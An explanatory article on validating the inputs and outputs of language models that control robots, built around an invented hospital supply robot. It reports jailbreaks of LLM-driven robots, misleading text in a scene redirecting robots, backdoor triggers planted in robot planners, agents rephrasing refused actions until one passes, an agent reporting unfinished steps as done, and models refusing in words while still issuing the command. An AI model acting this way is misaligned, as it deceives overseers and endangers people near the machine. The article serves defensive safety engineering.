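# Input and output validation for language-model agents that control physical systems: why it is treated as a safety control

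## How a language model comes to move a machine, and what validation checks

A large language model (LLM) is a model trained on text, and often on images, that produces text, code or commands in response to an input. Since about 2022, robotics researchers have connected LLMs to machines so that a person can state a goal in ordinary words and a robot, vehicle or industrial plant carries out the steps. The model only outputs a string of symbols or numbers, which other software turns into motion through an actuator (a part that produces a physical effect, such as a motor, valve or brake).

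Input validation checks that a request, sensor reading or document is well formed, current, plausible and from an authorized source before the model's use of it can affect the machine. Output validation checks that a plan or command from the model is well formed, permitted and safe in the present state before the machine carries it out. A component called the validator performs these checks during operation and can pass, change or reject what it checks. Engineers disagree about how much safety a validator provides. That depends partly on where in the chain it sits and what information it receives there.

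### From request to motion

*Trust in LLM-controlled Robotics* (Huang, Karthick V B and colleagues, 2026) divides an LLM-controlled robot into modules. A planning module uses sensor data to break a request such as "clean the kitchen" into a sequence of actions. A translation module converts the sequence into a script, basic motor commands or calls to the robot's software. The hardware executes these, the sensors register the outcome, and the planner receives the new state.

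Real systems have more steps than this. In *Agentic AI for Robot Control* (2026), a speech recogniser first turns an utterance into text, and a "router" LLM then classifies the text as conversation or instruction. Only instructions reach the planning model. If the recogniser transcribes a room number incorrectly, the number is already wrong when planning starts and can stay wrong even if every later step works correctly.

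*Architecting Large Action Models for Human-in-the-Loop Intelligent Robots* (2025) describes a system in which MoveIt2, a conventional motion-planning package, plans the path of the robot's arm. In one version, the LLM writes only a formal description of the problem, and a deterministic solver works out the plan. The plan is logically sound for the problem as described, but the LLM's description may be wrong.

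The controller, which sits below the planner, is fast conventional software that turns a target, such as a speed or a valve opening, into signals for the actuator many times a second. Language models are slower. *ROSClaw* (Cardenas, Arnett and colleagues, 2026) describes a software layer between LLMs and robots that run the Robot Operating System, a widely used robotics platform. The paper reports that a model takes one to three seconds to answer and that sending the message takes at most a tenth of a second. People and machines keep moving during that time, so a command that suited the scene the model worked from may no longer be suitable when it arrives.

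A robot can receive a valid command and still fail to do the job. The software in *Frontier LLMs Enter the World of Robotics* (2026) checks that each motion target is feasible before execution, and separately records what the model proposed, what command was sent and what the robot did.

### Four uses of the model

The model may cover a small part of this chain or nearly all of it, and the possible places for a check shift accordingly.

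In the most cautious arrangement, the model advises an operator. In a process plant, for example, the model reads alarms and trends and suggests a lower feed rate, and the operator decides whether to enter the change. Input validation can check the plant data and procedures that the model receives, and output validation can check the advice before it reaches the screen. *ADMITBench* (2026), a framework for evaluating such advice, compares each suggestion with the rules and models in a profile of the plant. A poor profile produces misleading verdicts, and the framework only partly captures human factors such as automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion too readily.

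LLM agents can go beyond giving advice. Those in *OperAItor* (2026) produce operator-level commands for chemical plants, and the paper warns of interventions that the plant can execute but that are undesirable in its current state. To catch such interventions, a validator in *Large reasoning models for abnormal situation management in safety-critical industrial processes* (2026) first checks each proposal against fixed limits on range, rate of change, waiting time between actions and number of actions. If the proposal changes a setpoint, the validator then simulates the next six hours and vetoes any action predicted to trip the plant or erode its safety margins. The model receives the reasons for a veto and may revise its proposal once. The simulator has no information about which disturbance is upsetting the plant, so its prediction can be wrong.

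A model can instead act as a planner that calls fixed skills. Engineers write and test the skills in advance, e.g., "navigate to a named place", and the model chooses among them, sets their order and fills in the arguments. Checking is comparatively easy here, because the output is short and its vocabulary closed. Liu, Sadikoglu and colleagues (2026), in *Physical Agentic AI*, built such a system for pairs of robots and gave one deterministic program, the Robot Orchestrator, sole authority to start a motion. Immediately before each skill runs, the program verifies that:

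- the chosen robot has the skill;
- the arguments are valid and match what the user asked for;
- the step is the next one that the workflow allows;
- the robot's current state meets the preconditions;
- any value that arises only during the mission, such as coordinates that a drone has just found, exists and is valid.

Liu and colleagues tested this in simulation on 20 missions, eight of which had injected faults. When the planner had all the rules in its prompt but nothing enforced them, the rate of false dispatch (commands sent to the robots that should not have been) was 23%. With the same prompt and the orchestrator enforcing the rules, it was 0%. The test included only eight faults, and each broke a rule that the orchestrator already contained. The result is good evidence that a program can enforce written rules on an LLM planner, but it doesn't show what happens with hazards that no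 rule covers.

The model can also write the control code. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (Li, Yin and colleagues, 2026) cites Code as Policies as an early system in which an LLM generated robot programs. The calls to the robot are then part of a longer program with loops, conditions and arithmetic. A person or a checking tool can read the program before it runs, refuse forbidden functions and try it in a simulator. However, reading the code can miss unsafe values that are computed only while it runs. For example, a program might set the robot's speed to the remaining distance divided by the remaining time. No line contains an excessive number, but the speed climbs steeply if the robot is still far from its target as the deadline approaches. A second check on each call as the program makes it would catch this.

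A vision-language-action model (VLA) covers nearly the whole chain, taking in camera images, an instruction and usually the robot's joint positions, and outputting motion commands directly. Kadam and Parsa (2026), in *Vision-Language-Action Models*, describe well-known examples such as RT-2, OpenVLA and π0 as single networks that map observations to actions. RT-2 divides the range of each movement into numbered bins and, as *Physical AI* (2026) explains, outputs an action as a string of integers. Other VLAs generate continuous values, often in "chunks" of several future movements. A validator can check either kind of output against limits on speed, force or workspace, but neither includes a readable plan or purpose to compare with the request, so a validator can't tell from the numbers alone whether the arm is reaching for the right medicine bottle.

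Some VLAs produce text before they produce motion. Ten of the 22 models that Kadam and Parsa compare predict something besides actions, in several cases a subtask in words. Two studies suggest that checking this text is a weak check on the movement. In *Do What You Say*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2025) show a robot whose text correctly named the soup as the next object while its gripper took the cream cheese. On tasks like those in training, the text in their experiments was right every time, and most failures came from the motion. In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026) had an annotator compare two versions of a driving model on 200 samples. Further training often improved the predicted path even where the written reasoning stayed the same or got worse.

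The alternative is to check the movement itself before execution, which takes time. *Pre-VLA* (2026) uses a learned model to score each candidate chunk in about 184 milliseconds on average. Kadam and Parsa list a generation time of 73 milliseconds per chunk for π0 and a control rate of up to 50 steps a second. At that rate, 184 milliseconds span about nine steps. The hardware differs, so the comparison is rough, but a check that long is hard to run in a fast control loop without slowing it.

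*Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proposes a decision gate that screens plans and an action gate that enforces physical limits on commands. If a VLA outputs only motion, the decision gate has no plan to screen.

### Message checks and safety controls

Input checking is much older than language models. Programmers adopted it to stop malformed data from crashing a program or corrupting its records, and it became a security practice because attackers could hide commands in an ordinary form field. Bad input usually damaged data or a service, and an operator could often restore a backup or run the job again. As Liu and colleagues point out, software frameworks for LLM agents still typically treat a tool call as something the agent can reverse or retry, but physical actions do not work that way. A filter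 that acts after a wrong output has released energy is too late, as in Li and colleagues' example of a misapplied surgical tool.

A text filter can look for content that is harmful wherever it appears, but a validator for a machine needs the state of the machine and its surroundings as well as the message. In an example from Huang and colleagues, "move forward" is safe in open space and catastrophic near a cliff or a person. The validator also has to run every time, because one acceptable answer to a request does not guarantee that the next will be acceptable. In Semiconductor Engineering's *LLMs Add Safety Risks To Physical AI*, Rajesh Velegalati, a security analyst at Keysight Technologies, says he often gets different outputs for the same prompt, and he asks for rules that apply at runtime where the AI meets the hardware.

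In safety engineering, a hazard is a potential source of harm, such as a moving arm near a person. A safety function is a function whose failure would raise the risk of injury, such as stopping a robot when a person enters its path. Functional safety is the part of safety that depends on control and protective systems working correctly. Many safety functions bring the machine to a safe state, in which the hazard is absent or acceptably low. Stopping the machine does not always achieve this, since a robot that halts across a fire exit creates a new hazard.

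A safety control is a measure that the risk assessment relies on to prevent or limit harm, and that engineers must therefore specify, test and maintain. Not all validation software has this status. The ROSClaw validator holds speed commands to a set maximum, blocks any interface that is not on a list and logs each decision, yet Cardenas and colleagues call these properties "enforced invariants, not formal safety certificates". Maintenance is part of the definition because plants and software change. The US cybersecurity agency CISA and its partners give guidance on AI in the computer systems that run physical plant in *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. The risks it lists include process models that drift over time and bypasses of safety processes.

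Engineers keep the evidence that a system is acceptably safe in a safety file, a set of documents that they maintain. The file contains hazards, requirements, design, test results and operating records. It also contains the safety case, which is the argument connecting this evidence to the conclusion that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use.

"Validation" has another meaning in this field. Validation of a safety function is the engineering work of showing, by analysis and test, that the function meets its requirements. People do this before a machine enters service and again after relevant changes, and it ends in a documented judgement. Input and output validation run inside the working machine and pass, change or reject each message. A robot can check every message it receives without anyone having shown that its emergency stop works. *ADMITBench* explicitly separates the two,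 stating that its verdicts on LLM advice do not replace hazard studies, functional-safety assessment or the verification of safety integrity levels, the graded reliability targets that engineers set for protective functions. If a risk assessment relies on a validator to perform a safety function, the validator itself needs to be validated as a safety function.

### An invented example: the hospital supply robot

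Imagine a wheeled robot that carries supplies around a hospital, with a speed limit of 0.8 m/s. The hospital, the robot and all its figures are invented. A nurse puts a box on its tray and tells it to take the box to room 12 quickly. The model works as a planner that calls fixed skills. It receives the request as text, along with the robot's latest position, and returns:

`move_to, room_12, 2.5 m/s`

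A jogging pace is a reasonable reading of "quickly", but the reply would have the machine move at that speed in a corridor with patients. The validator runs seven checks in order before the controller receives anything.

| Check | What the validator compares | Kind | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Does the message parse? | The reply with the expected form: action, place, speed | Output | Pass |
| 2. Is the action permitted? | `move_to` with the list of allowed skills | Output | Pass |
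| 3. Does the place exist? | `room_12` with the hospital map | Output | Pass |
| 4. Is the speed within 0.8 m/s? | 2.5 m/s with the limit | Output | Fail |
| 5. Is the load secured? | The tray's latch sensor with "closed" | Output | Pass |
| 6. Is the position reading recent? | The reading's time stamp with the clock | Input | Pass |
| 7. May this speaker give the order? | The nurse's identity with the list of entitled staff | Input | Pass |

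The command fails the speed check, so the robot stays where it is. The validator could return the reason to the model and wait for a new proposal, as ROSClaw does, or it could lower the speed to 0.8 m/s and pass the command on. Lowering the speed doesn't change the errand the nurse gave, but sending the robot to a different room would. If a plan replaces the user's destination with another just because the other is valid, the orchestrator of Liu and colleagues rejects it.

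The speed limit matters more than the two numbers suggest, because kinetic energy grows with the square of speed:

E = ½mv²

If the robot and its load weigh 100 kg, they have 32 joules of kinetic energy at 0.8 m/s and about 313 joules at 2.5 m/s, nearly ten times as much.

The input checks come last, after the model has already used the inputs. They are still input checks because they check a speaker and a sensor reading, and they work as long as they finish before the wheels turn. The hospital could equally well reject an unauthorized speaker before the model runs. But the age of the position reading should be checked immediately before the new command takes effect, because the reading gets older while the model computes. If the robot is already rolling at 0.8 m/s and the answer takes the one to three seconds reported for ROSClaw, the robot travels between 0.8 and 2.4 metres in that time.

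The load check counts as output validation because it tests the command against the present state. A `move_to` that is acceptable with the latch closed is dangerous with it open. The check depends on an accurate latch sensor, just as position checks depend on an accurate position reading. If the planner and the validator both use the same false position reading, both protections fail from a single cause, which engineers call a common-cause failure.

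*A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026) describes a similar robot in a care home, ordered to visit rooms 12, 15 and 18 before 15:00, bring water if needed and leave residents undisturbed during rest periods. Its framework checks the plan against intent, policy and ethics before execution, compares it with the state of the world before and during execution, and enforces safety continuously while the robot moves. The hospital's seven checks don't cover rest periods, and they all finish before the robot sets off, so they cannot respond to a patient who steps into the corridor ten seconds later. A separate safety function must stop the robot for that patient, e.g., a laser scanner that triggers the brakes whatever the model's command was.

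The validator's speed check is a safety control if the drive electronics don't cap the robot's speed and the risk assessment relies on the check to keep the robot slow near patients. The hospital then needs evidence that the check works. If the drive electronics cap the robot at 0.8 m/s regardless of what the controller requests, and the risk assessment relies on that cap, the check does little more than block commands the robot could not carry out.

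## The failures that validation is meant to catch

The hospital robot's validator caught the jogging pace because the commanded speed, 2.5, exceeded the limit of 0.8. But if the speech recogniser transcribes the nurse's "fifteen" as "fifty", the model returns a well-formed command for a real but wrong room, at a permitted speed, and all seven checks pass. A check can stop only failures that show up in the data it compares, and whether a failure shows up there depends largely on where it starts.

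### Accidents and attacks

Safety engineers have long divided human errors into unintentional ones and intentional ones, such as sabotage or deliberate neglect of a rule. *Safe Systems with Unsafe Agents* (Bellay, Balint and colleagues, 2025) applies this division to AI agents and pairs twelve known causes of human error with counterparts in a model. Fatigue, for example, corresponds to a decision that needs more context than the model can process. The paper reports no experiments, but the division has a practical consequence for validation.

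Suppose a validator misses one bad command in a thousand. If the model makes one bad command a day by mistake, one gets through about every three years. An attacker doesn't have to wait. If each attempt has an independent chance p of getting through, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is

P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a validator has a 0.1% chance of missing each malicious command, an attacker who makes a thousand independent attempts has about a 63% chance of getting at least one through. This figure understates the risk, because attackers learn from refusals and a fixed rule with a gap lets the same command through every time. The miss rate for ordinary mistakes is therefore a poor predictor of the miss rate under attack.

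The same fault can be accidental or deliberate. A robot's position reading may be wrong because a lens is dirty or because somebody is feeding the robot a false signal. Errors from a dirty lens will probably look odd, but a competent attacker will choose a false position that looks normal.

### Faults in what the model receives

Even when a request is heard correctly, a name in it may fit two people, or the speaker may say the wrong thing. *LLM-Driven Robots Risk Enacting Discrimination, Violence, and Unlawful Actions* (Azeem, Hundt and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a misstated instruction that leads a robot to contaminate food-processing machinery. In the hospital, a misheard number could send medicine to the wrong patient. The robot can repeat the destination and wait for a yes, which catches a mishearing but not a nurse's mistake about the number. Checking the destination against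 the delivery record catches both, provided the record is right. For ambiguous names, the validator can require exactly one match in the staff list and ask the speaker which person they mean if it finds two.

Sensor data can be old, or it can be fresh and wrong. The time stamp in the hospital's sixth check deals only with age. To catch a false position, the validator can use the robot's own top speed. Between two readings Δt seconds apart, the robot's true movement must satisfy

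|x₂ − x₁| ≤ v_max · Δt + ε

where ε allows for measurement error. At 0.8 m/s and ten readings a second, a jump of more than 8 cm plus the error is physically impossible, and the validator should hold the robot until another sensor settles the matter. But an error that grows by one centimetre per reading can stay under the limit, and after a minute it amounts to six metres. The robot would then turn where there is no corridor, or where there is a bed. Only a comparison with an independent source, such as a wheel counter or a fixed marker on the wall, would reveal the drift.

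Models that take in documents and camera images also take in any text these contain, and they have no firm boundary between descriptions and instructions. Researchers at the University of California, Santa Cruz, and Johns Hopkins University found that misleading text in a robot's surroundings can misdirect it, according to Labroots' *Researchers Show AI Robots Vulnerable to Text Attacks* (2026). The most direct defence is to compare the model's command with the user's request, as Liu and colleagues' orchestrator does. This comparison would catch the changed command if a sign sent the robot to another ward, but not if the sign changed something the user never specified, such as the route.

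Some orders come from people who have no right to give them. The hospital's check on who is speaking would stop a visitor who told the robot to bring a box of medicines to the exit, but it would not stop an authorized person with bad intentions. In a home, that person may well be the robot's owner. Azeem and colleagues designed their tests partly around technology-facilitated abuse, which means using devices to stalk, spy on or coerce someone.

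### Faults that arise in the model

Models sometimes invent information they lack, which Bellay and colleagues call confabulation. A healthcare agent might make up a patient's symptoms and then recommend a dangerous treatment. In a robot's plan, an invented room or skill is easy to catch because the validator has lists of the real ones, but an invented state is harder to catch. If the model writes that a tray is latched, the validator has to read the latch sensor itself rather than rely on the model's text, because the load could fall on someone's foot if the tray isn't latched.

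The agent's reports of completed actions also need validation. Bellay and colleagues describe an agent that completes two steps of a five-step task and reports all five as done. If the robot reports a delivery that never happened, a ward may wait for supplies that are still in the corridor. The validator should therefore check that the tray's weight has changed before accepting the report.

A skill's name can mislead too. Bellay and colleagues mention a function labelled "deliver pizza" that fires a cannon. Checking names against a permitted list would not catch this, so an engineer has to test what each skill does before adding it to the list.

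A safety instruction given early in a long exchange may lose its influence on the model's next action as further instructions, sensor reports and replies accumulate. For example, a nurse might tell the robot at eight o'clock to stay out of room 9 because the patient is in isolation. By noon, after handling sixty other messages, the model might plan a route through room 9. Repeating the rule in the prompt helps, but in the test by Liu and colleagues, a planner with all the rules in its prompt still caused false dispatches. Storing the constraint in the validator is safer because later messages can't displace it. A person or program must still recognise the nurse's remark as a rule and add it to the validator.

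A number in the wrong unit can still look right. Suppose the nurse asks the robot to stop one metre from the bed, but the skill takes its distance in feet. The model writes `1`, and the robot stops 30 cm from the bed. A range check that accepts anything from zero to ten would not catch the error. The message format should include the unit, and the validator should reject a number without one. A fixed minimum distance from beds would add a second safeguard.

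Rewording a request can also change the model's output, even when the meaning stays the same. Huang and colleagues cite research in which "Pick up the red ball from the table" and "Grab the red ball off the table" could make a robot behave differently, although language models handle such rewording well in text-only tasks. Testing one phrasing therefore doesn't show how the robot will respond to another.

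This instability can also undermine validators that return a reason and wait for a new proposal. Bellay and colleagues warn that an agent may keep rephrasing a refused action until some version gets past the policy. This can happen without anyone intending it, because the agent is pursuing its task and its repeated proposals work like the attacker's repeated attempts in the formula above. Limiting retries reduces the risk, as in the process-plant validator that allows one revision.

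An attacker can corrupt a model's training before the robot enters service. Al Nahian, Altaweel and colleagues (2025) showed in *MuTRAP* that robot planners built on seven language models could carry a hidden trigger that produced the attacker's harmful plan in at least 97% of cases. They also demonstrated the attack on a laboratory robot with a toy knife and a toy hand. Without the trigger, the planners scored between 99.4% and 100% for correct behaviour, so an acceptance test with ordinary requests would have found almost nothing wrong. Xie and Wei-Kocsis (2026) warn that corrupted models can also reach robots through open repositories.

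Buyers can control where their models and training data come from, but a validator can help even when that control fails. The validator receives the harmful plan as a list of readable steps, so a rule that forbids using a knife on a person blocks the plan whatever caused it, including a trigger nobody has detected. It protects only against harms that someone has written a rule for.

### Faults in the command

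A malformed command has a missing bracket, an unknown field or a sentence where a number should be. If the validator rejects it, nothing moves, which is usually safe. The command can cause harm if software infers the intended meaning or runs only the part it can parse. For example, if a plan is cut off between "release the load" and "apply the brake", running the first part would release the load without applying the brake. The validator should therefore accept only complete messages.

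Malformed output has sometimes protected against misuse by accident. According to Huang and colleagues, attempts to misuse robots often fail because the resulting commands contain logical errors or call functions that don't exist. A validator that repaired such commands would remove this protection.

Impossible or out-of-range values are the easiest failures for validation to catch, because a computer can reliably compare a number with a limit. The wording of the rule still matters. "Reject any speed above 0.8" lets through −2.5, which drives the robot backwards at a jogging pace. It also lets through "not a number", a special value that computers produce for calculations such as zero divided by zero, because testing whether that value is greater than 0.8 always gives false. "Accept only speeds from 0 to 0.8" rejects both.

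An action can be within every limit and still be dangerous in some situations. For example, driving off at 0.5 m/s is usually safe, but it could injure a patient who is leaning on the tray, and none of the hospital's seven checks detects people.

A sequence of actions can be harmful even when each action is harmless on its own. Bellay and colleagues call these mosaic actions. *PROTEA* (Altaweel, Al Nahian and colleagues, 2026) presents a dataset of them, along with more direct harms, built from household plans in a simulator. It contains 91 harmful behaviours in six groups, including fire hazards, contamination and the loss of important items. Fifty are explicit and take four to six actions, such as putting paper on a stove and switching it on. The other 41 take six to 13 actions and cause harm only in combination, as when soap is put into a cup and the cup is later emptied into a coffee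 machine. In the hardest plans, at least five harmless steps separate the actions that combine to cause harm, so a check that covers only the last few commands would miss the connection.

In the researchers' simplest example, reported by Popular Science, a robot throws away a cardboard box, which is harmless unless the robot put someone's medication in it a few steps earlier. Altaweel and colleagues had a real robot arm put a medicine container in a bin to show that a machine can carry out such a plan. Their defence, also called PROTEA, uses a second LLM to judge each step in light of the earlier ones.

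### Harmful instructions that models accept

A model can also understand a clear request and agree to it when it should refuse, even if the data, the model's memory and the form of the command have no faults. The person making the request may be malicious or may not realise that the task is harmful.

Azeem and colleagues, at King's College London, Carnegie Mellon University and the University of Birmingham, tested this on four chatbots available in December 2023. In the prompt, they described a robot that had arms and a camera system that gave accurate text descriptions, and that could speak and make phone calls. They then asked the model to fill in a table judging a list of tasks. Thirty-one were harmful, ranging from theft and blackmail to taking away a person's mobility aid, and others were ordinary chores included as a baseline. Each model rated the tasks twice, once for difficulty alone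 and once for both difficulty and acceptability.

| Chatbot | Harmful tasks rated acceptable, of 31 | Harmful tasks rated feasible when asked only about difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| HuggingChat (Llama 2) | 10 | 13 |
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 8 | 17 |
| Gemini | 3 | 7 |
| CoPilot (GPT-4) | 1 | 4 |

Each of the four models approved at least one seriously harmful task. The only harmful task that all four approved was moving mobility aids out of their users' reach without permission. When the task is described only in terms of objects and places, it looks like tidying. A hospital robot might properly move an empty wheelchair out of a corridor, and whether this does harm depends on whose chair it is and whether that person agreed. A validator would need to get that information from a source other than the command.

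Whether the models accepted a harmful task depended heavily on its wording. All four rejected "sexual predation" by name, but ChatGPT and HuggingChat accepted a task that described photographing a shower room at regular intervals. A filter that looks for alarming words would also miss such tasks, because people who give harmful orders have no reason to label them as harmful.

The study later appeared in the *International Journal of Social Robotics*. King's College London's *Robots powered by popular AI models risk encouraging discrimination and violence* (2025) describes the test subjects as robots, but in the safety test the researchers put questions to chatbots and no machine moved. Calling a task feasible is also not the same as doing it. Each condition was run only once, which is too few times to rank the models, and all four have since had successors. A single run is enough to support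 a finding that a system is unsafe to deploy, because the researchers require only one dangerous answer for that, as one failed critical part would ground a new aircraft. They also point out that zero failures would not have shown any particular robot to be safe.

Tests on machines began at about the same time. In 2024, a team at the University of Pennsylvania induced harmful behaviour in every attempt on three platforms. Li and colleagues list these as NVIDIA's Dolphins self-driving model, a wheeled Clearpath Jackal with a GPT-4o planner and a four-legged Unitree Go2 that used GPT-3.5. Dolphins ran in a simulator, according to HotHardware's *Forget Unhinged Chatbots, It's Shockingly Easy To Jailbreak AI Robots*. Penn Engineering's *It's Surprisingly Easy to Jailbreak LLM-Driven Robots* reports that the team informed the manufacturers before publication. The results showed that the refusals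 companies had trained into chatbots did not protect the robots of that time.

Larger tests followed, mostly in simulated homes. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) summarises several. SafeAgentBench (2024) has 750 tasks, 450 of them hazardous, and the agents rejected only 5–10% of the hazardous instructions. AGENTSAFE (2025) tests perception, planning and execution separately on 1,350 hazardous tasks. It found models that recognised hazards well but still refused almost nothing. This suggests that better cameras and image recognition won't by themselves produce safer commands.

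Risk rates vary widely among newer models. In the robot-related part of *ForesightSafety Bench* (2026), the overall rate was 9.02% for GPT-5.2 and 69.41% for Claude Haiku 4.5. Replacing one model with another may therefore change the validator's workload severalfold, even if the robot and the rules stay the same. Most of the models tested did worse on social norms and on complying with safety rules than on protecting equipment and surroundings.

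*SayDo* (2026) tests whether a model behaves as safely when it controls a robot as when it only talks about one. The researchers kept the task and the information constant, varied how much control the model had, and recorded 11,480 episodes. Three leading open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, carried out hazardous instructions as robot controllers far more often than they endorsed them in chat, usually after pointing out the hazard. Three closed models didn't show this gap, but some of them gave in after a single reassurance from the user, and others were too cautious about harmless tasks. Across the tests, models abandoned refusals after pushback about twice as often in the robot simulator as in chat.

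The open-weight result matches a pattern that Huang and colleagues report from earlier attacks, in which a model refuses in words but still issues the command. The check therefore has to apply to the command itself, as with the robot that named the soup in its text but picked up the cream cheese. The closed models' results also suggest that the nurse saying "It's fine, go ahead" should not switch off a rule unless the hospital has given her that authority.

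### Incidents outside the laboratory

These studies used simulators, chat windows and supervised laboratories. Reports from public places are fewer and much less informative.

In June 2026, a humanoid robot performing martial-arts moves at a public show in Xinjiang, China, kicked a small child in the stomach. The child doubled over in pain but was not seriously injured, according to local press reports cited in the Hungarian news article *Botrány a robotbemutatón* (Mandiner, 2026). *Humanoid Robot Kicks Small Child in the Stomach During Public Demonstration* (Prada, 2026) reports that engineers said the robot was functioning "as intended".

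*Roboții umanoizi încep să creeze probleme*, an article in the Romanian newspaper Adevărul, describes two more cases. In one, reported in September 2026, a humanoid in China kicked its developer during a demonstration and knocked the remote control from his hand. He avoided a second kick and was unhurt. In the other, a customer pushed a humanoid in an electronics shop in Saratov, Russia, and the machine moved towards him with kicking motions until staff intervened. The newspaper points out that programming, a reaction to contact or a remote operator could explain the movement, and that the video doesn't show that the robot decided to attack.

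None of these reports shows that a language model chose the motion, so they are not evidence of the model failures described above. Nor can an injury rate be calculated from them, because nobody has published how many hours such robots spend near the public. In the Xinjiang case, if the engineers are right, the kick was a valid command that the robot executed correctly, and it was dangerous because a child was within reach of the robot's leg. A check on the distance to the nearest person, repeated during the movement, could have prevented the injury, as could a barrier in front of the audience.

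### The failures applied to the hospital robot

The table shows how each failure could affect the invented supply robot. "Either" in the second column means the failure can be an accident or an attack.

| Failure | Origin | Consequence for the hospital robot | Relevant check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misheard or ambiguous request | Accident | Medicine goes to room 50 instead of room 15 | Read-back to the speaker; comparison with the delivery record |
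| Stale or false sensor data | Either | The robot turns too early and hits a bed | Time stamp; limit on change of position; independent sensor |
| Instruction hidden in text or a scene | Attack | A sign sends the robot to another ward | Comparison with the user's request |
| Order from someone not entitled | Either | A visitor has medicines brought to the exit | Speaker's identity against the staff list |
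| Invented object or state | Accident | The robot sets off with the tray unlatched | Lists of real rooms and skills; direct reading of the latch sensor |
| Lost constraint | Accident | The robot enters an isolation room | Rule stored in the validator |
| Wrong unit | Accident | The robot stops 30 cm from a bed instead of one metre | Unit required in the message; fixed minimum distance |
| Different answers to the same input | Accident | One delivery takes an empty corridor, the next a crowded waiting room | Check of every command; limit on retries |
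| Corrupted training | Attack | After months of normal work, the robot blocks a fire exit | Control of model sources; rules on the command whatever its cause |
| Malformed command | Either | The plan ends before the robot applies its brake | Rejection of incomplete messages |
| Impossible or out-of-range value | Either | The robot drives at 2.5 m/s among patients | Acceptance only within stated limits |
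| Harmful instruction accepted | Either | The robot takes away a patient's wheelchair | Rule on patients' belongings; patient's consent |
| Action dangerous in context | Either | The robot drives off while a patient leans on the tray | Distance to people, before and during motion |
| Harmful sequence of harmless steps | Either | The robot puts medicine in a box and later takes the box to the waste room | Record of each container's contents; check of the whole plan |

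## The view that safe behaviour should be trained into the model

Some dangers, such as a patient leaning on the tray, don't show up in a command, and others depend on whose wheelchair the robot is moving. One response is to train the model to recognise such dangers so that it rarely proposes a harmful action. Kim and colleagues, who favour separate guardrails, discuss this training as the main alternative.

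### Why place safety inside the model

A planner that receives the nurse's words, the camera image and the history of the errand has much more information than a validator that receives only `move_to, room_12, 0.5 m/s`. Engineers could also send the words and the image to the validator, but it would need to be a trained model to interpret them, so somebody would still have to train a model to recognise danger.

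Nobody can list every hazard in a home or hospital beforehand. Kim and colleagues repeat the rule that a soft toy must not go on a hot stove, which comes from *Gemini Robotics* (2025), Google DeepMind's first report on its robot models. An engineer who writes that rule also needs others for tea towels, plastic bowls and aerosol cans. *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, 2025) draws on a US surveillance system that gathers about 500,000 injury reports a year from roughly 100 hospitals. Many describe accidents that few people would think to list. In one, a three-year-old had a pill from his grandmother's pill case in his mouth.

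A filter could not help that child, because the robot in the room has issued no command to block. A model that understands the scene can tell the grandmother at once, as the researchers propose in their test. If someone asks a robot to hand a child a hot coffee, a filter can only refuse, while a model can put the cup out of reach and offer the child something else.

### How developers train for safety

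The most common method uses people's preferences. Developers first train the model to imitate good responses. The model then produces pairs of responses to the same request, and a person marks the better one. For the hot coffee, response A hands over the cup and response B puts it out of reach. A second model, called a reward model, learns to give each response a score r that predicts these choices:

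P(B preferred to A) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_B − r_A))

If B scores two points more than A, the formula predicts that people will choose B about 88% of the time. The developers then adjust the original model so that its responses earn higher scores. Kim and colleagues accept that such training can substantially reduce undesirable outputs. But the training depends on what the raters can judge, and a rater who reads a plan may not notice that the robot's arm would pass over a patient's face.

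Written principles, often called a constitution, can replace many of these individual judgements. In Constitutional AI, a method first used for chatbots, a model drafts a response, criticises the draft against a principle and rewrites it. The developers then train on the rewritten version. A model, rather than a human rater, then compares pairs of responses using the same principles. DeepMind has developed a "Robot Constitution" inspired by Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics, according to pixelsham's *Google Gemini Robotics*, a repost of an Ars Technica article.

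Developers can also put a constitution in the prompt without training the model. The data that TensorFlow distributes for DeepMind's first robot-safety benchmark include such prompts. Developers can change a prompt more quickly than a model, but the model may not follow the prompt, as the false dispatches in Liu and colleagues' test showed.

A third method trains the model on physical danger directly. Jindal and colleagues generated examples that require a model to work through a robot's physical limits before it answers. One robot in their tests may lift up to 10 kg with one arm, must use both arms between 10 and 20 kg, and may not lift anything heavier. To point out the objects it can lift, the model must estimate each weight from a picture and apply the rule. They trained models to imitate written reasoning of this kind and then used reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers.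 The resulting models scored higher on safety understanding than all the leading models in the study.

The written reasoning helps an engineer find out whether an error came from the weight or from the rule. Every model in the study gave safer answers when it had more computation to reason with, but reasoning takes time, and a moving robot can't always wait.

### How the ASIMOV benchmarks work

DeepMind measures this kind of judgement with a series of benchmarks called ASIMOV. The first appeared in *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*, by researchers at DeepMind and Princeton University. Semantic safety concerns dangers other than collision that depend on what objects are and how people use them.

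For the second version, ASIMOV-2.0, Jindal and colleagues used a generator model to write scenarios from real injury reports and a list of robots' physical limits. A critic model could send the scenarios back for improvement, and other models turned some of them into images and videos. Human raters then supplied the correct answers.

| Part | Size | Task for the model | Scoring |
|---|---|---|---|
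| Injury (text) | 319 scenarios | Name the likeliest injury and its severity, then judge how a proposed action would change them | Share of multiple-choice answers that match the raters' |
| Video | 287 clips of 5–10 seconds | Recognise the risk and give the last moment at which a robot could prevent the injury | Share of correct answers; error in seconds |
| Constraints (images) | 164 pairs of an image and a limit | Point to what the robot may safely handle | A violation if any point falls on a forbidden object |

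The researchers discarded items on which the raters disagreed too much. This makes the answers more reliable, but it also removes ambiguous scenes, which a robot will encounter in practice. The constraint scoring also has a gap, because a model that points at nothing commits no violations. A low violation rate is therefore a good result only if the model also finds the objects it may lift.

In September 2025, the best models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic named the most likely injury in text correctly 92.3% of the time on average. They did worse at judging actions, with top scores of 74% for an action's effect on safety and 66% for the severity of the injury that might still follow. Judging actions matters more for a robot, because it has to choose what to do.

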